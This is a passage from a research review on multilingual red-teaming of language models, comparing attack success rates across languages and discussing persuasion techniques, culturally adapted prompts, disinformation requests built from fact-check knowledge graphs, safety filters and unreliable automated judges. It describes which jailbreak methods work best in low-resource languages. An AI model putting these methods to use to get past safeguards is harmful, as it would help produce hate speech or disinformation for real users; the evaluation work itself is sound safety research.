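The Telugu messages took about five times as many tokens as the English ones, but the two may have been about the same length. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, break some scripts into much smaller pieces than others. Dawar and colleagues found that translated versions of the same questions needed 7.2 times as many tokens in Telugu as in English with Qwen3's tokenizer, and 3.9 times as many with DeepSeek's. Talokar and colleagues do not name the tokenizer they used, but a ratio of five is about what one would expect from Telugu messages of ordinary length.

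The low similarity is harder to interpret. A small language model turned each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the team measured how close the lists were. A score of 0.509 could mean that the attacker strayed from the plan when it wrote in Telugu, or that the small model represents Telugu badly. Some difference is also normal even between runs of the same plan, because the attacker adapts to the target's replies. The team did not compare two English runs of the same plan, which would have shown how much difference to expect.

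The results with safety filters hint that the target, at least, understood the messages. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which tries to detect jailbreak attempts, lowered Qwen3-Next's AgentHarm score by 3.8% in English and not at all in Telugu. OpenAI's moderation service lowered it by 12.5% in English and 2.4% in Telugu. These filters may work poorly in Telugu, or the wording may have made the harm harder to detect. But instructing the target to refuse harmful plans lowered the score by 36.7% in Telugu, almost as much as the 38.9% in English. So the target could often recognise the harm in the Telugu messages once instructed to look for it.

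### Reasons to expect worse results in isiXhosa

STING's results suggest that fluency in the target language does not strictly limit attackers that already handle many languages. With a strong English plan, Qwen3-Next and its smaller relative attacked about as well in Telugu as in English. This may not hold for isiXhosa or isiZulu, the languages in which Marx and Dunaiski's automated attacks did worst.

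Qwen's developers have put much more work into Telugu. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the smaller attacker, includes reading test results in 80 languages that the models support, including Hindi, Urdu, Telugu, Ukrainian, Afrikaans and Kiswahili. The test, from *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), has 122 language variants. The Qwen report leaves out 42 of them as "unoptimized", including isiXhosa and isiZulu. Qwen3-Next came out a few months later and probably has similar gaps.

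An English plan may also help least where the attacker's command of the language is worst. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that a model answers in another language in two stages. It first finds the answer in a form that depends little on the output language, then puts it into that language in its last few layers. They tested this by asking two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, to translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into text, to check whether the right meaning had appeared at an earlier layer in any language other than the source.

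They then calculated how many of the wrong answers came from the last stage:

share of failures due to wording = (right at some earlier layer − right at the end) ÷ wrong at the end

Suppose a model finds the right meaning for 80 words out of 100 but gives the right final answer for only 40. Then 40 of its 60 failures, or 67%, happened because it could not put the meaning into the right words. This last stage caused more than half of Llama 3.1's failures in 78% of the language pairs. It caused 91.1% of the failures from Spanish into Marathi. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did better on the four pairs tested, but the last stage still caused a large share of its failures.

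If attacks work the same way, a plan from Gemini 3 Pro means the attacker model doesn't have to work out the strategy, but it still has to write the message, which is the stage most likely to fail in a low-resource language. Qwen3-Next seems to have written well enough in Telugu, but a model that could not write isiXhosa would produce a bad message even from a good plan. The evidence is indirect because translating a single word is far simpler than writing a persuasive message, and Bafna and colleagues do not claim that their finding holds for every task.

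In the same experiment, Aya-23, which does not officially support Telugu, reached the right meaning for 84.6% of the Spanish words but only 25.3% of the Telugu ones. An attacker that understood so little Telugu would struggle to follow the target's replies, even if it planned in English.

The kind of target also matters. An agent needs clear instructions, and Talokar and colleagues allowed the attacker to leave technical names such as usernames and file paths in English. The AgentHarm score depends on whether the agent takes the right actions with the right details, so a stiff message in the wrong register can still score well if the agent understands the request. The same message would probably do worse in a chatbot test built on role-play.

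## Persuasion and local knowledge that translation does not supply

Good grammar alone does not make a prompt convincing. For example, a letter in Thai asking for donations may contain no errors but give the reader no good reason to donate. It may use the wrong register, addressing an elderly stranger as if she were a school friend. Or it may promise her a deduction on her American tax return, which shows that the writer knows little about Thailand.

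Register is part of fluency, but persuasion and local knowledge are separate skills. A fluent writer can argue badly, and someone who follows Thai politics closely may write clumsy Thai. A translator can preserve an argument written in English, perhaps with some loss, but a faithful translation can't add facts about Thailand that were missing from the English.

Researchers can measure register and persuasion separately. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model translated five emails, including a request and an apology, three times each: once with only an instruction to translate, once with a note on the recipient's cultural background, and once with detailed guidance on Japanese norms. Native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate each version was and how willing they would be to do what it asked. None of the attack studies below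 collected a comparable willingness rating.

### Persuasive prompts in four Indian languages

Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, tested persuasive prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, but nobody composed the prompts in those languages:

1. GPT-5.1 wrote 120 example prompts in English. Each applied one of six techniques, such as logical appeal or authority endorsement, from the list that Zeng and colleagues had compiled.
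2. With these examples as a guide, GPT-5.1 rewrote 300 harmful questions using every technique, which gave 1,800 English prompts. Its instructions asked for framing that would be familiar from everyday Indian life.
3. Google Translate put the 1,800 prompts into the four languages.

Two annotators assessed the 120 English examples for persuasion, and the paper reports how closely they agreed but not their ratings. Nobody assessed whether the translated prompts were still persuasive. One native speaker per language rated 50 of them on five-point scales, and the averages were 4.62 for fluency, 4.87 for preserving the meaning and 4.73 for preserving the harmful intent.

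Mondal and colleagues also compared numerical representations of the English and translated prompts. They found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.88, which they treat as evidence that translation preserved the persuasive intent. But the measure compares meaning, so an unconvincing paraphrase could score just as well.

The targets were five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of prompts whose answers Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4 or 5 on a five-point harm scale. In a sample of 100 answers per language, Gemini counted 73% as successful attacks, while human annotators counted 67%.

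For three of the targets, the team also sent the original questions without any persuasion. Persuasion raised the average ASR in the four Indian languages by 31.6 percentage points for Gemma3-4B, 39.1 for Qwen3-8B and 11.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper doesn't give the gains in English, but they can be worked out from its tables:

| Target | English, plain | English, persuasive | Gain (points) | Indian languages, plain | Indian languages, persuasive | Gain (points) |
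|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 39.0% | 85.4% | 46.4 | 42.3% | 73.9% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7% | 77.9% | 40.2 | 38.4% | 77.5% | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 67.3% | 40.3 | 58.3% | 69.2% | 11.0 |

### How much persuasion survived translation

The Qwen3-8B results are the best evidence that persuasion remained effective after translation. Plain questions worked about equally well in English and in the Indian languages, and persuasion increased success by almost the same amount in both. Google Translate seems to have kept whatever made the English prompts effective against this model.

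Llama's gain was small because the plain questions already worked 58% of the time, which left persuasion less room to raise the success rate. The translated prompts succeeded slightly more often than the English ones, so the small gain doesn't show that they were weak.

Gemma's average combines very different results across languages. Persuasion raised the success rate by 39 to 42 points in Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, but by only 3 in Punjabi. Plain Punjabi questions already succeeded 61% of the time, far more often than plain questions in the other languages. That high baseline can't fully explain the small gain, because persuasive prompts reached 82% in Bengali but only 64% in Punjabi. The Punjabi translations were rated highest of the four for fluency (4.80) but lowest for preserving harmful intent (4.59). Poor translation can't fully explain the small gain either, because the same Punjabi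 prompts added 38 points against Qwen3-8B.

A gain in ASR therefore depends on the target as well as the prompt. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that tried to persuade simulated people to donate money. The models consistently scored higher in Japanese than in English, apparently because the simulated Japanese listeners were easier to persuade. A tester who looked only at the scores might conclude that the models argued better in Japanese.

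Persuasion can also lower the success rate. Plain questions about political lobbying already succeeded more than 90% of the time in the Indian languages, and the persuasive versions did 9 to 12 points worse on all three targets. Disguising a request that a model would have answered anyway may make it less clear.

If translation damages tone more than content, formal appeals to authority should survive it better than creative scenes. The averages over all five targets are consistent with this. The best technique in English was misrepresentation, which passes the request off as something harmless, such as research for a play, while the best in the Indian languages was authority endorsement. But much of this difference comes from Sarvam-M, an Indian model on which authority endorsement succeeded 33% of the time in English and 79% in the Indian languages. On the three targets in the table, the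 two techniques were within about 2 points of each other in English and 1 point in the Indian languages.

These results come from single-message prompts in languages that Google translates well. They show that persuasion written in English can still work after a good translation. The study had no prompts composed in Hindi or Punjabi, so it didn't test whether a native writer would have been more persuasive.

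### Replacing foreign details with local ones

GPT-5.1 could add some Indian details from its training. One Hindi prompt, for example, cites the Reserve Bank of India alongside Europol, the European police agency. Other harms depend on local disputes that an English test set may never mention. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, gives region-specific misinformation and sensitive political speech as examples from Southeast Asia, and argues that people should write such tests in the region's own languages. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, a report by Singapore's media development authority, IMDA, on an exercise in late 2024, says that no single party can test across all these languages and cultures.

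Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, measured what local details add. They started from the same English prompts and made 500 direct translations and 500 culturally adapted versions each in Japanese, Korean, Thai and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The adaptation method comes from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, and involved both people and models:

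1. Experts on each language and culture collected local news, legal information and cases from online communities.
2. A language model replaced the details of each English prompt with labelled slots, such as the target of an insult and the place.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the slots with local material and wrote the prompt in the local language.
4. The experts reviewed the adapted prompts for naturalness and checked that they kept the original intent.

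For example, a request to disparage a group of people in New York became one about people from Kansai in the Japanese version. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the direct translations, so a difference between translators can't explain the results. However, the paper describes expert review only for the adapted prompts, and that review may account for part of their advantage.

The targets were four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. ASR is the share of prompts for which GPT-4.1 found that the answer broke the policy for its risk category. GPT-4.1 also scored each prompt's cultural depth from 0 (no local context) to 3 (deeply local):

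| Language | ASR, translated | ASR, adapted | Gain (points) | Depth, translated | Depth, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 9.1 | 0.04 | 1.74 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 11.8 | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 | 0.15 | 2.51 |

The adapted prompts had a higher ASR in all 16 pairs of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. The gains ranged from 2.6 points for EXAONE 3.5 to 18.6 for Gemma 3 12B, both in Khmer. When Choi and colleagues split the results by risk category, adaptation raised the ASR in 44 of 48 combinations of language and category. The largest exception was Korean misinformation, where it lowered the ASR by 15.5 points. Each combination has only about 42 prompts, so individual results like this one are uncertain.

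The translated prompts averaged 0.17 out of 3 for cultural depth. The design made a score near zero almost certain, because a faithful translation of a prompt about New York contains nothing specific to Japan. The score confirms that the two sets differ as intended, but it is not separate evidence that translation weakens attacks.

### Whether an adapted prompt is still the same request

A request to insult people from Kansai differs from a request to insult people in New York. A model may comply with one more often than the other because its safety training covered one group better, even if both prompts are equally well written. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many red-teaming conclusions rest on comparing the success rates of unlike things.

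Requests about Kansai are more relevant for testing how a model would treat users in Japan, and their higher ASR suggests that translated tests understate the risk. To find out which attacks are better written, however, a tester needs to compare requests that are equally harmful and equally familiar to the target.

The Japanese results give some support to the objection. GPT-4.1 also rated how well each prompt fitted its risk category, from 0 to 5. The translated Japanese prompts averaged only 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, while the adapted versions averaged 4.25 and 4.83. These two categories also had the largest gains in ASR, 14.1 and 20.0 points. Many of the translated prompts may hardly have asked for the intended kind of harmful content. If so, the adapted prompts succeeded more often partly because their requests were more clearly harmful.

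Improved fit can't explain the Thai results, because average fit barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.31, while Thai had the largest gain in ASR. Local detail doesn't explain the differences between languages either. Khmer gained the most cultural depth and Thai the least, yet Thai's ASR rose more. The comparison covers four languages, so it is only suggestive.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate local content from the extra detail that comes with it. They wrote 600 prompts of each of four kinds, all from the same underlying requests, and sent them to three models without any further jailbreak method. ASR is again the share of prompts that GPT-4.1 judged successful:

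| Target | English, generic | English, detailed US setting | Korean, generic | Korean, detailed Korean setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

Detail raised the ASR for all three models in Korean, but lowered it for Llama in English. Kim and colleagues conclude that detail alone can't explain the gains, and that Llama fails to recognise threats set in a culture it has little knowledge of. This is plausible for Llama, but detail raised the ASR for EXAONE, a model specialised in Korean, more in English (8.3 points) than in Korean (5.0), so its Korean gain needs no cultural explanation.

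The reported "culture effect" of 35 points for Llama is the difference between detailed Korean prompts and detailed English ones. But these prompts differ in language as well as setting, and even the generic prompts did 16 points better in Korean. Korean prompts about the United States, or English prompts about Korea, would have separated the effect of language from that of setting.

Another of their experiments better isolates the value of sourced knowledge, because every prompt was in Korean. Averaged over four targets, the ASR was 17.3% for plain translations, 19.7% when GPT-4.1 adapted the same English prompts to Korea without outside sources, and 28.1% when the prompts drew on collected Korean laws, court decisions, news and online discussions. Fixed templates filled with Korean names and places reached only 17.9%, so local names alone added little, although the rigid templates may also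 have lowered the rate.

So a model that can write Korean still benefited from material it had not generated on its own. The same is probably true of Khmer, since models have much less text about Cambodia to learn from. But the objection applies to part of the gain, because new facts change both the request and how convincing the prompt is.

### Giving the attacker local fact-checks

Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, supplied local knowledge to the attacker model directly. They wanted to test whether models would write disinformation, which depends heavily on local people and disputes. Their source was 9,815 articles from fact-checking websites, in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. The method works like this:

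1. A program groups similar false claims into clusters, each of which represents a wider story, such as a set of rumours about one election. This produced 501 clusters.
2. GPT-4o turns each cluster into a knowledge graph, a list of the people, places and organisations involved and the relationships between them.
3. The attacker model, also GPT-4o, uses the graph to write a request for a misleading tweet in the chosen language.
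4. GPT-4o checks that the request is harmful, and the attacker rewrites it if it is not.
5. A member of the team who knows the language and culture reads every request and flags any that are incoherent or are not misinformation.

Requests that still failed after review and rewriting counted as unsuccessful attacks. So the review would catch badly garbled Hindi, but a stiff request in the wrong register could pass.

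The graphs show that this kind of knowledge varies more by country than by language. None of the five people who appeared most often in the Indian graphs were among the top five in the American ones. Within each country, the names were much the same in both languages. Translating American disinformation into Hindi would therefore produce a test about the wrong people for India.

Cuevas and colleagues compared the graphs with two simpler ways of supplying knowledge. In one-shot prompting, the attacker received a single random claim. In few-shot prompting, it received all the claims in a cluster. ASR is the share of requests for which GPT-4o scored the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harm. The figures below are averages over four targets, two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models. The last column comes from a repeat of the whole process with Llama 3.1 70B as the attacker:

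| Language and country | One claim | Cluster of claims | Knowledge graph | Knowledge graph, Llama attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US | 66.8% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| Spanish, US | 57.3% | 60.3% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| English, India | 59.0% | 69.7% | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| Hindi, India | 57.5% | 69.3% | 81.2% | 29.5% |

With GPT-4o as the attacker, the overall average rose from 60.1% with one claim to 68.5% with clusters and 74.0% with graphs. (The paper gives these steps as relative gains of 14% and 9%.) The total gain over one-shot prompting was much larger for India (17 points in English and 24 in Hindi) than for the United States (about 7 points in each language).

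These gains don't measure the difference between having local knowledge and having none, because even the one-shot attacker received a real local claim. The topics also differed, since the random claims included isolated rumours, while the clusters kept only stories that several claims shared. Some of the gain may therefore come from stories that models repeat more readily, which is the same problem as with the adapted prompts. GPT-4o also served as attacker, target and judge, and the team warns that GPT-4o's ASR as a target may be too high because the attacks had already got past its safeguards once.

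### Knowledge does not replace fluency

An attacker can use a knowledge graph to choose whom and what to write about, but still has to write the request. A model with poor Hindi would therefore have better material, but its grammar, register and phrasing would not improve.

The results with Llama as the attacker suggest that this can matter a lot. In English, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B lowered the average attack success rate by 3 points for the United States and 6 for India. In Hindi, the same replacement lowered it by 52 points, from 81.2% to 29.5%. The paper describes the success rates as relatively stable when Llama writes the attacks, which is true of every row except Hindi.

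A lack of material about India is unlikely to explain Llama's lower success rate in Hindi, because its English attacks about India still succeeded 71% of the time. Unwillingness to write disinformation is also an unlikely cause, unless Llama refused more often in Hindi than in English. Llama's Hindi attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against GPT-4o (40.9%) and GPT-4o mini (41.6%), although these targets had complied with 94.5% and 97.9% of the Hindi attacks written by GPT-4o. This would make sense if more than half of Llama's Hindi requests were unusable against any target.

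The paper does not give a cause. The most obvious explanation is poor Hindi, but Llama may also have built worse graphs from the Hindi articles, since the team reran the whole process. Giving both models GPT-4o's graphs and having native speakers rate their Hindi prompts would show whether the writing was the cause.

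## Telling a weak attack from a target that did not understand

Llama's Hindi attacks may have failed because they were badly written, but the ASR alone can't confirm that. A low ASR in a low-resource language has four possible causes:

- The prompt did not carry the harmful intent, because the attacker or the translator garbled it.
- The target did not understand the prompt.
- The target understood the prompt and refused.
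- The target gave a harmful answer, but the judge missed it.

Only a refusal is evidence that the target is safe.

### Four probabilities behind one number

For a single prompt, the measured ASR is roughly a product of four probabilities, each of which applies only to the prompts that got through the stage before it:

ASR = P(prompt carries the intent) × P(target understands it) × P(target gives a harmful answer) × P(judge flags the answer)

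The figures below are invented to show how this can mislead a tester:

| | English | Weak language |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt carries the intent | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Target understands it | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Target gives a harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Judge flags the answer | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Measured ASR | 27% | 20% |

The target looks safer in the weak language, although it complies with 60% of the requests it understands there and only 30% in English.

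A model can also look less safe because it has learnt more of the language. If the target's comprehension in the weak language rose from 0.70 to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the ASR would rise to 27%. Something like this may have happened between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, which *TukaBench* tested on its African-written prompts in Amharic. Off-target answers fell from 50.2% to 27.4%, while ASR rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

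For simplicity, the formula assumes that the judge never flags a harmless answer and that a garbled prompt never produces a harmful one. In a conversation, the prompt, the target and the judge can each fail at every turn.

### Plain requests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers judge whether each target had understood the prompt. They tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. The prompts were split evenly among hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. The team adapted 172 prompts from existing English test sets and wrote the other 228 for Nigerian settings. Every prompt states its harmful aim openly in a single message, with no role-play.

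A native-speaking linguist corrected Google Translate's drafts of the Yoruba prompts. A native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts from scratch, because Pidgin has no standard spelling and machine translation struggles with its mixture of languages. The translators had instructions not to soften anything.

Two native speakers per language then scored the answers on three yes-or-no questions: whether the answer was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. The results come from a 30% sample, or 120 answers per model in each language. ASR is the share of sampled prompts that drew a harmful answer. Each cell gives the refusal rate, the ASR and the comprehension rate:

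| Target | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 5 / 60 / 68% | 0 / 25 / 28% | 4 / 48 / 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 13 / 98% | 55 / 6 / 92% | 67 / 12 / 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 18 / 50% | 1 / 41 / 72% | 37 / 23 / 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 16 / 74% | 0 / 31 / 31% | 36 / 31 / 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 34 / 82% | 0 / 11 / 8% | 8 / 46 / 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 13 / 99% | 1 / 1 / 8% | 27 / 28 / 87% |

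The average ASR over the six targets was 26% in English, 19% in Yoruba and 31% in Pidgin. The targets gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English because they understood only 40% of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 79% of the English ones. They also refused much less often in Yoruba (10% against 36%), so the lower ASR was not due to more refusals.

Aya 101's ASR was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and its comprehension was 40 points lower. Dividing ASR by comprehension gives 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba, so Aya seems to have complied just as readily in Yoruba when it understood the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same division gives 22% in English and 100% in Yoruba.

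The abstract contrasts refusal rates of up to 69% in English with rates as low as 0% in Yoruba, but these figures come from different models. Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts, refused 55% of the Yoruba ones. The three models that never refused in Yoruba refused between 5% and 38% of the English prompts.

In Yoruba, helpfulness (whether the answer engaged with the substance of the request) also depended on comprehension. Across the six models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.81 in Yoruba, but only 0.20 in English and 0.15 in Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B was helpful on 3% of the Yoruba prompts. The harm categories show a similar link between comprehension and ASR. Of the Yoruba prompts, the targets understood those about stereotypes best (50%), and the ASR for these was 26%, the same as in English. For harmful instructions, comprehension fell from 69% in English to 38%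 in Yoruba, and ASR fell from 27% to 12%.

### Problems with the comprehension scores

The raters had to infer comprehension from the answers, which didn't always work. They judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the raters may not have counted short stock refusals as understanding. Gemini refused even more often but scored 98%, perhaps because its refusals included explanations. GPT-4o mini's apparent improvement in Yoruba, from 50% to 72%, may therefore only reflect fewer refusals. Its ASR more than doubled, to 41%, which is the study's clearest case of a target that understood Yoruba but was less safe in it.

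Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite problem, with more harmful answers in Yoruba (11%) than understood prompts (8%). The raters scored harm and comprehension independently, so an answer could count as harmful even if the model had not understood the prompt. Llama sometimes repeated the Yoruba prompt word for word, and a repeated insult could count as hate speech. Some of the measured harm may therefore be text copied from the prompt.

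People produced or corrected every translation, and no attacker model wrote any of the prompts. Most prompts therefore probably carried their intent, although the paper reports no ratings of them. This makes the low Yoruba scores better evidence about the targets than about the writing. Qwen3 32B's ASR was 1% even with corrected prompts, so a tester who got 1% from it with model-written Yoruba would have no grounds for blaming the attacker. The study can't show how much further an attacker's bad Yoruba would lower the rate, or whether persuasion would work in Yoruba.

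### Counting off-target answers

A cheaper way to estimate comprehension failure is to count off-target answers separately from refusals, which *TukaBench* calls deflections. GPT-4.1 labelled every answer as harmful, refused or deflected. These are the averages for 16 targets on all the prompts except the mixed-language ones:

| | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (ASR) | 15.8% | 17.2% |
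| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

ASR hardly changed, but the targets refused much less often in the African languages. Without the deflections, the harmful share rises from 16.8% in English to 21.5%, and for GPT-3.5 it rises from 41% to 68%, even though that model's plain ASR fell slightly. The unrelated and garbled answers that Marx and Dunaiski saw in isiZulu and isiXhosa would also count as deflections.

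A model can also deflect a prompt it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro understands English but deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, so some of its off-target answers may have been a way to avoid the request.

Leaving out misunderstood prompts also changes the mix of prompts being compared. The requests that a target still understands in Igbo may be the short, blunt ones, which are also the easiest to refuse. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) repeats its main comparisons using only requests that Gemini could recover from both versions of a prompt, but it treats the results as a secondary check because translation itself affects which requests remain.

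### Testing comprehension separately

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), the targets were agents that received a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. A separate task tested comprehension by having the models summarise each harmful goal in English. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters managed this for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Kiswahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language.

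These small models also looked safer in the four languages. Among the requests for which they fetched the page, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7%. Nawal and colleagues then split the requests by whether the model had understood the translation, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text:

| Translated request | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in the four languages |
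|---|---|---|
| Understood | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Not understood | 63.8% | 53.7% |

Harm fell only where the models had not understood the request. It stayed as high as 53.7%, probably because the web page was in English and already contained the harmful material.

In another experiment, the request was in English but the answer had to be in Igbo or Kiswahili. An automated audit of the small models' non-harmful answers classified 17.9% as genuine refusals and 79.2% as failed answers or excuses about the language. For four commercial models, the share of genuine refusals was 81.3% in Igbo and 90.9% in Kiswahili. Comprehension failure therefore accounts for much less of the apparent safety of stronger models, although nobody checked the audit's labels by hand.

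A target may also be able to understand a prompt but fail to do so when it answers. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, gave ten open models harmful requests with changed spelling, including Arabic in Latin letters. To test comprehension, Bin Safi showed the models four possible meanings and measured the probability of each answer letter, so they had no chance to refuse. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters. When it answered them normally, it refused only 5%, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

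The target seldom complied either. Across the ten models, 64.2% of responses to respelled Arabic were off topic, and only 1.0% of all responses in the study contained specific harmful content. A separate comprehension test can therefore overestimate how often a target understands a prompt in normal use.

Fewer refusals can also mean that the target understood the request but its safety training did not take effect. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Yet a pattern in the models' internal activity, learnt from high-resource languages, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones, often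 even when the models did not refuse the harmful prompts.

Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, though, not harmful answers. The models may have answered some of the prompts they did not refuse with off-topic text, as happened in Bin Safi's tests.

### Two judges, one set of conversations

Singhania and colleagues also scored their MM-ART conversations with Llama Guard 3, which gave an average ASR of 11.2%, a fifth to a quarter of the figure from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both judges detected more harm in languages with non-Latin alphabets. The team read a selection of the conversations and found that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe replies that Claude flagged. Llama Guard was usually right when it did flag a reply.

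If Claude caught 90% of the harmful replies (an invented figure), Llama Guard caught only about 20%. A gap that large could hide almost any difference between two attackers, so ASRs from different judges are not comparable.

Both judges read English translations, so their disagreement did not come from how well they knew Hindi or Japanese. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that judges disagreed strongly on answers written in English. Translating the answers can also change the verdict. Nawal and colleagues found that, for the four lower-resource languages in their study, labels for the original answers matched those for English translations between 72.4% and 94.7% of the time, but no native speaker checked which label was right.

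### Judges in low-resource languages

*TukaBench* has the most detailed recent comparison with native speakers. Three speakers of each of six languages labelled answers from five targets to the same 50 prompts, and the majority label served as the standard. The table shows how often each judge chose the same label:

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
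| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

GPT-4.1, whose labels produced the benchmark's main results, may have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers labelled 32.7% of the answers to 50 prompts as harmful and 34.9% as refusals. On the full set of prompts, with the same targets and languages, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18.4% as harmful and 65.9% as refusals. The 50 prompts may have been more effective than the rest, but the paper describes them as representative. If they are, GPT-4.1 mislabelled many harmful or off-target answers as refusals, and the benchmark's attack success rates for African languages are too low.

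GPT-4.1's accuracy also depended on the target. In Igbo, it agreed with the native speakers on 44.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 72.3% of GPT-5.2's. Errors like these can distort a comparison between two targets in the same language.

Other studies have found better agreement between automated judges and people. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual people who checked 5% of its answers in Indian languages. STING's human reviewers confirmed almost all of the refusals its judge reported, perhaps because a refusal is easier to recognise than harm. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares a safety classifier, Qwen Guard, with human labels on 50 prompts per language. The classifier and the labels agreed on 100% of the answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Kiswahili. But the human labellers read Korean translations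 of the answers, so translation errors may explain part of the difference between languages.

Researchers often skip this kind of check where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used a model as a judge. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages. The survey also cites a study of 25 languages in which the judges' average kappa was only about 0.3 and they were least consistent in low-resource languages.

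### Controls that would separate the causes

Harmless prompts can show how much of a low ASR comes from the attacker's writing and how much from the target's comprehension. The attacker writes one set, matched to its attacks in length, style and difficulty, and a native speaker writes another. Suppose the target gives relevant answers to 70% of the native speaker's prompts and 42% of the attacker's. The target then understands about 70% of well-written prompts, and the attacker conveys its meaning in about 60% of its own (0.42 ÷ 0.70). This assumes the attacker writes harmful and harmless prompts equally well.

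The matching matters because a target that can answer a one-line question in isiXhosa may still fail to follow a long role-play. The topics should also be clearly harmless. *TukaBench*'s harmless prompts closely resemble its harmful ones, and GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the harmless ones in English.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) used harmless prompts in this way to study spoken requests that mix languages. Off-target answers to harmless prompts rose from 4.6% for single-language requests to 16.7% for mixed-language ones. The share of harmful requests that succeeded also rose, from 16.4% to 20.9%, although poorer comprehension should have lowered it. The targets' safeguards were therefore probably weaker for mixed-language speech.

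Native speakers should also rate the attack prompts before any target receives them. A rater who has not seen the English goal can write down the request as they understand it, and a second person can compare this with the goal. The share of prompts that match is a direct estimate of how often they convey the intended request. The raters can score fluency and register separately, since a clumsy prompt may still be clear.

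A model is a poor substitute for these raters, as the fluency scores for Hitu showed. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges' scores with native speakers' scores for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for correctness of the language, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. *TukaBench* paid native speakers $0.20 per answer rated, and at that price three people could each rate 200 prompts for a total of $120.

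To correct for the judge, native speakers need to label a random sample of the target's answers. This gives the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, s, and the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, f. The corrected rate is then:

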